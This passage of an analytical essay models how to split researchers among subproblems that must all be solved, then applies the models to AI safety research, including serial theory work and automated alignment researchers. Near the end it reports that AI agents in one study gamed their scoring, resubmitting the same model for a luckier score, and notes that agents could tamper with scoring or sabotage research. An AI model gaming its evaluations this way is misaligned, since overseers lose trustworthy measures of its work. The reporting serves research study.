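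That limit depends on the exponential tail. Suppose instead that the difficulties have Pareto tails with $\alpha = 1$ and minimum work contents in the ratio 1 to 3. The chance of missing a distant date is then approximately the sum of the chances for the two subproblems, and the best shares are proportional to the minimum work content raised to the power $1/(1+p)$. With square-root returns ($p = 1/2$), the smaller subproblem gets 32% even for a date centuries away. The expected finishing time is infinite here, but minimizing the chance of missing the date still gives a single best split.

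Even extreme differences in average difficulty may not affect the best split. Suppose two subproblems fit Cotton-Barratt's model with limits, both with a lower limit of 1 person-year. One has an upper limit of 10 person-years and the other 10,000, so their averages are 3.9 and 1,086. With lower limit $x$ and upper limit $y$, the chance of success after $z$ person-years is $\ln(z/x)/\ln(y/x)$, so the upper limit again only divides the chance by a constant. An even split therefore maximizes the chance of solving both within ten years. It gives chances of 85% and 21%, or 18% for both. If a planner applied the power rule to the averages instead, the easier subproblem would get about one part in 77,000 of the pool. It would advance by only 0.04 person-years in a decade, which is below its lower limit, so the chance of solving both would be zero.

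Equal shares do need a hazard rate that starts above zero. If one subproblem consists of two exponential steps that people must do in order, doubling the work on it roughly quadruples its small chance of success. For a close date it should then get two thirds of the pool, and a single-step subproblem one third, whatever the average difficulty of either. (The number of steps is something researchers might know even when they can't estimate the difficulty.)

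Being able to move people later doesn't change the best initial split when the date is close. In the running example, an even split is still best, although moving everybody to the remaining subproblem after the first success makes the small chance of finishing both in time about 41% larger.

### Why the likely last subproblem loses its priority

Under an even split, the larger subproblem still finishes last 75% of the time. But in most of those cases, the project misses a one-year deadline by a long way, and a few more people wouldn't change that. The split matters only when both subproblems turn out to be easy enough to finish in time. Among the cases where both are done within a year, the smaller one finishes last 48% of the time.

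Minimising the expected finishing time gives weight to every case, and the most to the longest ones, where the larger subproblem usually causes the delay. If the goal is instead to finish by year ten, cutting a delay from thirty years to twenty-five is worth nothing. Better estimates of difficulty won't settle a disagreement about which goal to use. A research manager who says that the field has five years, and also that most people should work on the hardest part because it will take longest, is probably mixing the two goals.

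Here too, the chance that a subproblem is impossible doesn't change the best shares, provided the pool has nothing else to do. If the larger subproblem has a 30% chance of being impossible, every chance of success in the table is multiplied by 0.7, so the same shares remain best.

### Giving up, and what to try first

If people can stop once one subproblem has failed, they save the time or money they would have spent finishing the others, so the order of work matters even with linear returns.

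Suppose researchers try the subproblems one after another. Each attempt costs $c_i$ and ends with a clear verdict, and subproblem $i$ fails with probability $q_i$, independently of the rest. After a failure, they drop the project. The chance that everything succeeds is the same in any order, so the best order is the cheapest. With A first, the expected cost is $c_A + (1-q_A)c_B$. With B first, it is $c_B + (1-q_B)c_A$. A should go first if

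$$\frac{q_A}{c_A} > \frac{q_B}{c_B}.$$

The rule is to start with the subproblem that has the highest chance of failure per unit of cost. It extends to longer lists because swapping two neighbours changes only their two terms in the total. The same problem arises in factories. Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar's *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem* considers an item that must pass every test in a final inspection and leaves the line at its first failure. The paper also allows for rework, which happens in research too.

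In the running example, suppose the two subproblems take exactly 2 and 6 person-years. If the larger one has a 60% chance of failure and the smaller one 5%, their ratios of failure chance to effort are 0.10 and 0.025. The larger one therefore goes first, and the expected effort is 6.8 person-years instead of 7.7. If the smaller one's chance of failure is 30% instead, its ratio is 0.15, so it goes first even though it is only half as likely to fail as the larger one. The expected effort is then 6.2 person-years instead of 6.8, because 2 person-years of work can show whether the other 6 are worth starting.

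The rule reverses if one success is enough. *Discrete Sequential Search* (Black, 1965) studies the search for a single hidden object, where the best plan ranks each possible look by its chance of finding the object per unit of cost. Both rules can apply to one project. *Project Scheduling with Modular Project Completion on a Bottleneck Resource* (Coolen, Wei and colleagues) models research projects made of modules. Every module must succeed, and a module succeeds if any of its activities does.

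Suppose one module has two independent approaches. One takes 1 person-year and works half the time, while the other takes 3 and works 60% of the time. The 1-person-year approach should go first because it offers a higher chance of success per person-year. The module then takes 2.5 person-years on average and fails 20% of the time, so its failure probability per person-year is 0.08. Suppose the project's only other module takes 6 person-years and fails 60% of the time, which gives 0.10. If the team finishes one module before starting the next and stops when a module fails, the 6-person-year module should go first. The project then takes 7.0 person-years on average, against 7.3 in the opposite order.

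### The monkey and the pedestal again

Teller's advice to train the monkey first follows from the one-shot rule if the pedestal can't fail. Business Insider's *People at Google X have a saying about productivity* quotes him stating this assumption: "You can always build the pedestal." With no chance of failure, the pedestal has a ratio of zero and goes last, however little work it takes. X's website gives the same reason as the rule for starting with the hardest part, which is to learn quickly whether to continue or move on, but it says only that this is "almost always best".

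Exceptions can arise in ordinary cases. Suppose training the monkey takes ten years and fails 95% of the time, while building the pedestal takes a week. The pedestal should still go first if its chance of failure is above about 0.2%. People usually start with the pedestal for another reason, though. Teller thought they want something to show when the boss asks for a status update.

Diminishing returns weaken the advice in another way. Return to square-root returns, with exact work contents of 2 and 6 person-years. The smaller subproblem is certain to succeed, and the larger one succeeds with probability $g$, which researchers learn only when they complete the work on it. If a share $e$ of the pool works on the smaller one meanwhile, up to 10%, and everybody finishes it after a success, the expected time until success or abandonment is

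$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{1-e}} + g\left(2 - 6\sqrt{\frac{e}{1-e}}\right).$$

We calculate that the best share is $g^2$, capped at 10%. With $g = 0.4$, the best share is 10%, the same as if success were certain, and the expected time is 6.32 years. Putting nobody on the smaller subproblem until the verdict raises the expected time to 6.8 years. With $g = 0.1$, the best share is 1%, which saves less than two weeks compared with putting nobody on it. Spending "zero time" on the pedestal is close to right when the monkey will almost certainly fail, but otherwise it wastes the time of people who would have been more productive elsewhere.

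### When to stop trying

Researchers seldom learn by a set date whether a problem can be solved. One reader of Cotton-Barratt's article imagined an engineer who gives a bridge design a 25% chance of being possible, and whose estimate would fall below 10% after a certain time without success. If the hazard rate for completing a possible design is constant, the estimate reaches 10% after 1.1 times the average time such a design would need. Earlier in the discussion, Cotton-Barratt had written that people hardly need this kind of updating for today's decision, since the value of working on a problem is its value if solvable times the chance that it is solvable. That seems right for the benefit of a fixed amount of work, but when to give up depends on how fast the estimate falls.

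Moroni (2022), in *Experimentation in organizations*, worked out the stopping point for a project with two tasks in a fixed order. Either may be impossible, and if it is feasible, it has a constant hazard rate. The efficient policy is to work at full speed on the current task as long as the chance of success from a little more work, times the value of success, exceeds the cost of that work. After that, the team abandons the project. If a feasible task takes one unit of work on average, the amount of fruitless work to accept is

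$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} + \ln\frac{V - c}{c},$$

where $q$ is the initial chance that the task is feasible, $V$ the value of completing it and $c$ the cost of a unit of work.

For example, suppose each task has a 50% chance of being feasible and, if feasible, takes 2 person-years on average. Completing both is worth 40 person-years of labour, with no discounting. The team should spend up to 5.9 person-years on the later task, by which point the chance that it is feasible has fallen to 5%. It should spend only up to 3.8 person-years on the earlier task, by which point the chance has fallen to 13%. The earlier task gets less effort because success on it only gives the team a chance at the later one, which is worth 15 person-years on average.

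Managers may stop sooner than this. In Moroni's model, the manager can't see workers' effort, and a worker who secretly slacks stays more optimistic than the manager, who thinks that real work has failed. The manager has to pay bonuses large enough to make delay unattractive, and longer searches require larger bonuses. In the one-task version with $n$ workers, the best contract for the manager ends the search after $n/(n+1)$ of the efficient time, which is half with one worker and 80% with four.

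Moroni takes the order of the tasks as given. *Optimal Sequencing and Resource Allocation in Research and Development Projects* (Granot and Zuckerman, 1991) models how to select activities as a project unfolds, and when to stop, to maximise the expected net present value. In certain cases, a greedy procedure for dividing resources is optimal.

How long researchers should persist also depends on their alternatives. In *When to Abandon a Research Project and Search for a New One*, McCardle, Tsetlin and Winkler (2018) asked how long a firm should work on an uncertain project when its only alternative is to look for another. In a plain-language account, they wrote that the firm can get a fairly accurate answer from just two numbers, the rate at which a search turns up new projects and the rate at which the firm usually completes them. The firm should move on sooner when it can find new projects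 faster.

In a simplified version, suppose half of all projects are feasible, a feasible one takes 2 years on average with a constant hazard rate, and the firm wants one success as soon as possible. It should then drop an unsuccessful project after 2.3 years if finding a new one takes a year, and after 1.3 years if finding one takes three months. When every subproblem on a list must be solved, a research field that gives up on one has to find a new approach to safety that doesn't need it. That search could take many years, so the field has reason to persist much longer than a firm choosing between products.

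## How well AI safety research fits the models

A field that can switch to another approach when it can't solve one subproblem doesn't have the fixed list of required insights that the models assume. AI safety may differ from the models in other ways too, and each difference changes how people should divide their effort.

### Some insights may replace others

There may be several routes to safety, each with its own required parts, and only one route would have to succeed. In the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith (2025) compares several ways of reaching a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. People could do all the research themselves. They could build what he calls an alignment MVP (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, and let it help with the rest.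 Or they could hold back AI development while they find ways to enhance human researchers, for instance by emulating human brains on computers.

Researchers also disagree about what a given route requires. Carlsmith has met people who consider conceptual alignment research almost the only work worth doing, and others who think it hardly matters. He defines conceptual research as work that people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it, because no experiment or proof settles the question in time. He assumes that a safe superintelligence needs a lot more of it, but he is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP doesn't need major advances of this kind. People who disagree this much would list different subproblems.

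If one solution makes another unnecessary, the best division of effort can reverse. Take the running example with exponential difficulties that average 2 and 6 person-years, and suppose that solving either subproblem is enough. With a share $e$ of the pool on the smaller one, the first success arrives at a yearly rate of

$$\frac{\sqrt{e}}{2} + \frac{\sqrt{1-e}}{6}.$$

This rate is highest when the smaller subproblem gets 90% of the pool, and the expected wait is then 1.9 years. When two subproblems are both required and their difficulties are known, the power rule gives the smaller one 10%.

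Most people probably believe something in between. If there is an even chance that either solution will do, and researchers find out when they have the first one, we calculate that the smaller subproblem should start with 64% of the pool, compared with 29% if both solutions are certainly necessary. Even splitting is justified once such a chance reaches about three in ten. A manager who wants to put most people on the hardest part therefore has to be fairly confident that nothing else could replace it.

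### Nobody has a complete list

One participant commenting on Nate Soares's post *A note about differential technological development* wrote that the field has no idea what solving alignment would involve, even in principle. Not knowing what the subproblems are is worse than not knowing how difficult the known ones are. Some of the subproblems missing from the list may be failures that nobody has seen yet. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on ten familiar kinds of misbehaviour. They point out that other kinds have no benchmark (a standard test), because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to justify one. They suggest training a model to forecast the failures of the next generation of AI systems from those of earlier generations.

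Long lists of research ideas don't show which subproblems must be solved. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field has far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. But a direction can be worth trying even if success doesn't depend on it.

When the list is incomplete, looking for the missing entries becomes a subproblem too, and other subproblems have to wait for it. Suppose there are two known subproblems of exactly 2 and 6 person-years, and a third of 3 person-years that nobody will notice until somebody has spent 1 person-year looking. If people look only after solving the first two, the finishing time is $6.32 + 1 + 3 = 10.32$ years. If they start looking on the first day, the search and the third subproblem form a chain of 4 person-years, and the best finishing time is

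$$\sqrt{2^2 + 6^2 + 4^2} = 7.48 \text{ years}.$$

The search then gets 29% of the pool from the start. The smaller known subproblem gets 7%, although it contains twice as much work as the search. Nobody could choose these exact shares in advance, because they depend on the size of an undiscovered subproblem. If the search finds nothing and its researchers then join the others, the search delays the finish by only about three and a half months.

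### Recognising a solution

The models assume that everybody can see when a problem is solved, which is doubtful for much of alignment research. Carlsmith distinguishes kinds of work by how people judge them. For some, people just check whether a number has gone up, such as a model's score for honesty. They judge empirical science using experiments and predictions, and he thinks humanity's record there is fairly strong. He thinks the record is weak for conceptual research, because disagreements are widespread and persist. Researchers already disagree about which existing alignment work is good.

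*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers how alignment research could fail if AI agents do it. The agents might sabotage the research, or humans and agents together might fail to find a solution and know that they have failed. The paper sets both possibilities aside and focuses on research that looks compelling but contains systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice. People would then be confident that they had aligned the next system when they hadn't.

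If accepted solutions can contain unnoticed errors, a long list of subproblems is much riskier. If each accepted solution independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 59% for five subproblems and 35% for ten. But as long as more effort doesn't change these chances, the best shares of effort stay the same, as they did when a subproblem might be impossible.

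Checking can reduce the errors, and it should start with the least trustworthy solution. Raising one solution's chance of being right from 50% to 55% raises the chance that every solution is right by 10%, while raising another's from 90% to 95% raises it by only about 6%. The least trustworthy solution may well be conceptual work finished years ago, so the people who check it needn't be working on the subproblem that will be solved last.

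Reallocation also depends on researchers recognising when they have solved the smaller subproblem. Otherwise they don't know when to leave it, and the split is in effect fixed. In the running example with exponential difficulties, this raises the expected finishing time from 7.07 to 8.39 years.

### Solutions that have to fit together

*So You Want To Make Marginal Progress*, a post by another alignment researcher, argues that the solutions to different subproblems must fit together. Similarly, if two crews dig a tunnel from opposite sides of a mountain and one starts before the surveyors have chosen a line, its section may not meet the other crew's.

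There is some evidence that fixes for AI systems can conflict. Chen and colleagues note that mitigating one alignment failure can worsen another, and cite work in which training a model to behave consistently reinforced its existing misaligned tendencies. When they later had an agent train a more capable model, they made the agent work on all ten failures together and rejected any method that significantly worsened one of them.

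To see how this affects the split, suppose that the smaller subproblem's solution has to match the larger one's. Work on the smaller one before the larger is solved remains usable with probability $g$, and otherwise researchers have to start again. With known difficulties and a share $e$ of up to 10% on the smaller subproblem in the meantime, the expected finishing time is

$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{1-e}} + 2 - 6g\sqrt{\frac{e}{1-e}}.$$

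The best share is $g^2$, capped at 10%. If early work has a 50% chance of surviving, the full 10% is still best, and the project takes 7.32 years on average, compared with 8 if everybody waits for the larger solution. If the chance is 20%, the best share drops to 4%, which saves about six weeks compared with waiting.

A moderate risk of misfit isn't a good reason to take people off the easier subproblem. But when early work will almost certainly be wasted, the advice to start with the hardest part is close to right, even if that part is sure to have a solution.

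### Is safety research more serial than capabilities research?

Some alignment researchers believe safety research has more serial work than capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. Serial work is work that extra people can't shorten.

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) expected work on "friendly AI", his term for an AI that is safe and beneficial, to be "mathier and more insight-based", whereas people could more easily build an unfriendly AI by cobbling many pieces together. Work on unfriendly AI would then be easier to divide among many people and would gain more from raw computing power. He concluded that slower economic growth is good for safety because it postpones the deadline. *Economic growth and parallelization of work* restates his reasoning as the claim that insights in safety work probably build on one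 another more than insights in AI work generally.

A commenter defending this argument named two problems that seem to need serial insight: giving an AI the right goals, and keeping those goals stable while the AI improves itself. The second may require properties that every part of the system has to respect. The commenter put the odds in favour of the key hypothesis at somewhere between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

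In a toy model by Soares, aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 can be split into 5-year chunks that different people can do at the same time, and the other 100 consist of four 25-year chunks. If such an AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if doing so gets all 900 parallel person-years done.

McNaughton's formula for one team per task applies here. With $m$ people, the finishing time is the larger of 25 years and $1{,}000/m$ years. Forty people are enough to finish in 25 years, and 4,000 people would take just as long. But if all forty began with the 5-year chunks, nobody would be free to start the long ones until year 20, and the work would not finish until year 45. Because the serial work is only a tenth of the total, a planner who compared amounts of work could easily leave it until later.

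Soares expects theoretical work on minds and goals to be the serial part. He cites Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, each of which he thinks needed somebody to spend years rethinking the basic concepts. He adds that fields often grow up around subtly wrong ideas, and a new generation has to learn the field before it can replace those ideas. Studying the behaviour of existing AI systems is more parallel, because many people can make observations at once.

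A commenter objected that all these examples come from mathematics or theory, which are unusually serial, and that engineering can absorb many people, as the speed of wartime technology development suggests. The reply was that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, but that many engineers could help once researchers have the right framework. Another commenter found the argument convincing only if success requires a comprehensive theory. If a less rigorous "craft" of alignment is good enough for the next AI system, people could use that system to help align the one after it.

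In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano disputes a premise that makes the serial view more plausible. He agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, when failure would be catastrophic. But he rejects Yudkowsky's claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then, and he thinks Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims. If early experiments teach a lot, then many people can contribute at once and progress depends less on a few theorists. This weakens the comparison with general relativity, but it doesn't refute Soares, since experiments can also come in long sequences.

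Neither side has measured how serial the work is. Soares offers historical analogies, and his figure of 25 years is an illustration that he considers fairly fast. Christiano mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them. To divide effort *within* safety, people need to know the serial floor of each subproblem, but not whether capabilities research has floors too. The comparison between the two fields matters when something speeds up both.

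Suppose that dangerous AI is ten years away and that both fields quadruple in size, with square-root returns. The AI then arrives after five years. The safety list in the running example would take 3.16 years instead of 6.32, so it would still be done in time. But if one of its subproblems has a floor of seven years, the list would take seven years with or without the growth, which is soon enough if the AI arrives in ten years but too late if it arrives in five.

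The amount of serial work may also change as people get better at dividing it. In the simple model in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, research can be limited either by the supply of research inputs or by "parallelization technology", the means of dividing work among many researchers and combining the results. Epoch AI says that a lack of inputs has usually been the more important limit in the past, but that this could change if automation makes inputs grow very quickly. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* accepts Soares's premise for the sake of discussion and asks for ways to divide such work. In Soares's toy model, dividing the four long chunks into five of 20 years each would save five years, but only for a field of at least 50 people. A field of 40 would still need 25 years to finish all the work.

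### When AI helps with one part more than another

AI tools are unlikely to speed up every subproblem equally. The table shows the effect of a tenfold speed-up on the running example with known difficulties, calculated by dividing the work content by ten and using the power rule again.

| What AI speeds up tenfold | Smaller subproblem's best share | Finishing time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 6.32 |
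| The smaller subproblem | 0.1% | 6.00 |
| The larger subproblem | 92% | 2.09 |
| Both | 10% | 0.63 |

Speeding up the smaller subproblem saves only four months, and solving it instantly would save no more. Speeding up the larger one saves over four years, and the other subproblem then needs nearly all the researchers. A tenfold speed-up of the larger subproblem alone saves about as much time as a threefold speed-up of both.

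These savings depend on people moving between subproblems. If 10% of people stay on the smaller subproblem and 90% on the larger, speeding up either one saves no time, because the other still takes 6.32 years. If people start with the same shares but join the remaining subproblem when theirs is done, both are finished in 6.03 years when the smaller is sped up and 2.43 years when the larger is, nearly as good as with the best shares. A research manager who can't predict which work AI will speed up can therefore get most of the benefit by moving people promptly.

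Uncertainty about difficulty makes help with the smaller subproblem more valuable, because that subproblem might turn out to be the harder one. With exponential difficulties and reallocation, speeding up the smaller subproblem tenfold reduces the expected finishing time from 7.07 to 6.05 years. Speeding up the larger one tenfold instead reduces the expected finishing time to 2.31 years.

Carlsmith expects uneven progress of roughly this kind. He is more optimistic about automating empirical alignment research than conceptual research, because developers can most easily train and test an AI on work they know how to judge. He isn't certain that empirical research will be automated first, since he finds today's AI systems decent at philosophy and conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments. If the larger subproblem is conceptual and AI helps only with the smaller, empirical one, the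 table gives a saving of four months.

He mainly argues that the empirical work would then help with the conceptual work. Automated researchers could run many experiments on scalable oversight, the use of AI assistance to judge work that people can't easily judge alone. They could study whether an AI that behaves well on tasks people can check also behaves well on tasks people can't check. They could also develop tools for inspecting what happens inside a model. This work would make it easier to trust an AI's conceptual research.

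We can add this effect to the running example. Suppose that solving the smaller subproblem makes the rest of the work on the larger one $s$ times as fast. If researchers do $u$ person-years of work on the larger subproblem before they solve the smaller one, the finishing time is

$$\sqrt{2^2 + u^2} + \frac{6-u}{s}.$$

The best initial share for the larger subproblem is $1/s^2$ when $s$ is above about 1.05. If $s = 3$, the larger subproblem starts with only 11% of the pool, and the finishing time falls to 3.89 years. With any speed-up of more than about 41%, it is best to start most of the pool on the easier subproblem. This supports Carlsmith's emphasis on empirical work if the spillover is real and reasonably large, although he doesn't argue for a particular balance. He also warns that the plan could fail for ordinary reasons, such as too little data, too little effort, or too little time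 left to use the automated researchers.

### What automated researchers have done so far

Chen and colleagues directly tested AI agents on measurable alignment work. They first released the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title, which drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", describes the result better.

They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature and the other agents' results, propose a training method, and use it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The overall score was a geometric mean, which falls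 to zero if the model fails to improve on any one benchmark, so it is somewhat all-or-nothing, like a list of required insights. The program also disqualified any method that significantly weakened the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the model trained with the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with these methods did better than the untrained models in almost all tests with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

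For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the humans closed 20%.

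This comparison can't supply a speed-up factor for the model. The humans submitted each idea once and couldn't improve it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues say that taking the maximum of so many noisy scores biases the agents' figure upwards, and they don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. They also acknowledge that their participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers. The costs are more informative. An agent cost about \$4 an hour to run, excluding the processors used for training, compared with \$150 for a researcher.

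Starting an agent from a human idea didn't improve its results, so people may not need to supply the ideas for this kind of work, though they still supplied the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues say their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and they haven't tested whether the fixes still work after extensive further training on other tasks.

Even measurable work may become more serial. A 30-minute training run lets agents try hundreds of ideas, but more serious failures might appear only when an AI has worked on a task for days. Each test would then take much longer, and Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training models to predict which experiments will work, so that fewer slow runs are needed.

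In another experiment, closer to the use Carlsmith has in mind, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the trained model scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Because Sonnet 5 was optimising for Petri results, this is weak evidence about failures that Petri doesn't detect.

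Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method. The researchers caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring.

### Why people may not follow the rule

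All the shares calculated so far assume that somebody directs the whole pool, but researchers and organisations mostly choose their own work. The post about the hardest part suggested that people flinch from it, and they may also have good reasons of their own to prefer the easy part.

In *Selection Biases in Complementary R&D Projects*, Choi and Gerlach (2011) study firms that need two innovations for one product. In the basic model, two firms have two periods, and each works on one innovation per period. The first firm to complete an innovation gets the patent on it. If different firms hold the two patents, they split the profit equally, because either firm could block the product.

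Suppose two firms have two periods to complete an easy innovation that is certain to succeed and a hard one with a 50% chance per attempt. If they start on different innovations, they complete both in time with probability 7/8. If both start on the easy one, the probability is only 3/4. Yet Choi and Gerlach show that both firms choose the easy one. When its rival starts there, a firm expects 12/32 of the product's value if it does the same, and 11/32 if it starts on the hard one. The easy patent is worth as much as the hard one, so each firm wants to claim it first.

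With two firms and two periods, this happens only if the easy innovation is very easy. We calculate from their formula that its chance of success must be at least 79% per period, whatever the hard one's chance. With no fixed end date, both firms work on the easy innovation if they are patient enough, because they then care more about how many patents they get than about when the product is ready.

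The bias is more general with more than two firms. A planner would put more firms on the hard innovation, but if each firm has only one attempt, the firms divide themselves equally, however different the difficulties are. Suppose each of ten firms has a 50% chance of success on the easy innovation or a 10% chance on the hard one. We find that a planner would put three firms on the easy innovation and seven on the hard one, which gives a 46% chance of completing both. An equal split gives 40%. If the firms have a second period, more than half of them start on the easy innovation.

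Differences in skill can cause crowding too. Suppose one firm can work only on innovation A, while a stronger firm can work on either, and every attempt has an 80% chance of success. The stronger firm should obviously take B. We calculate that it does better for itself by competing for A first, since nobody can take B from it, and this lowers the chance of completing both from 95% to 79%. (Choi and Gerlach illustrate the same point with chances of two thirds, but at that value we find that the stronger firm is indifferent.)

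Several parts of Choi and Gerlach's model depend on patents. A researcher who publishes a solution can't stop others from using it, and doesn't bargain over the value of the finished whole. But researchers also compete to be first, and credit may not rise in proportion to difficulty. In the model, a firm earns nothing until both innovations exist, which discourages firms from crowding into the easy one when the hard one is unlikely to succeed. Researchers can get credit for a partial result immediately, even if nobody solves the rest, so they could favour easy work more than firms do.

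In the running example, suppose both subproblems bring equal credit to whoever solves them first, and each researcher joins the group that offers the better chance of getting it. With exponential difficulties and square-root returns, 90% of the pool goes to the smaller subproblem. If everybody moves to the larger one once the smaller is solved, the expected finishing time is 7.50 years, five months longer than with the best shares. But if follow-up work on the solved subproblem still offers enough credit that nobody leaves, the expected time is 19.2 years. By this calculation, rewards that keep people on finished topics cause far more delay than the initial rush to the smaller subproblem.

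Giving credit for each solution in proportion to how much it brings forward the finishing date would correct the initial split of effort. Solving the larger subproblem at the start would bring the expected finish forward by 5.07 years, and solving the smaller one would bring it forward by 1.07 years. Solving the larger one should therefore earn 4.7 times as much credit, even though it takes only three times as much work on average.

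Choi and Gerlach's remedy for duplication probably wouldn't work in AI safety research. Their remedy is to let all firms that make the same innovation at the same time use it. The two firms in the basic model then choose different innovations, because firms with the same rights compete away their profits, which makes duplication less profitable. Researchers who make the same discovery can both keep the credit, and sharing credit more generously might make duplication more attractive.

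Specialised firms face a different problem, a war of attrition in which each waits for the others. Biagi and Denicolò conclude that the best policy to counter this rewards early innovators more generously than late ones. Firms wait because they must pay for research that is worthless if the others fail. A salaried researcher doesn't face that cost directly, but someone choosing a career might, and so might a funder reluctant to pay for one part of an agenda when the other parts look neglected.

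The two problems call for somewhat conflicting rewards. A bonus for early success would discourage waiting, but the easiest subproblem will usually be solved first, so the bonus would also attract more people to it. A funder could avoid some of this conflict by paying for early work on the hard subproblem, whether or not it has succeeded.
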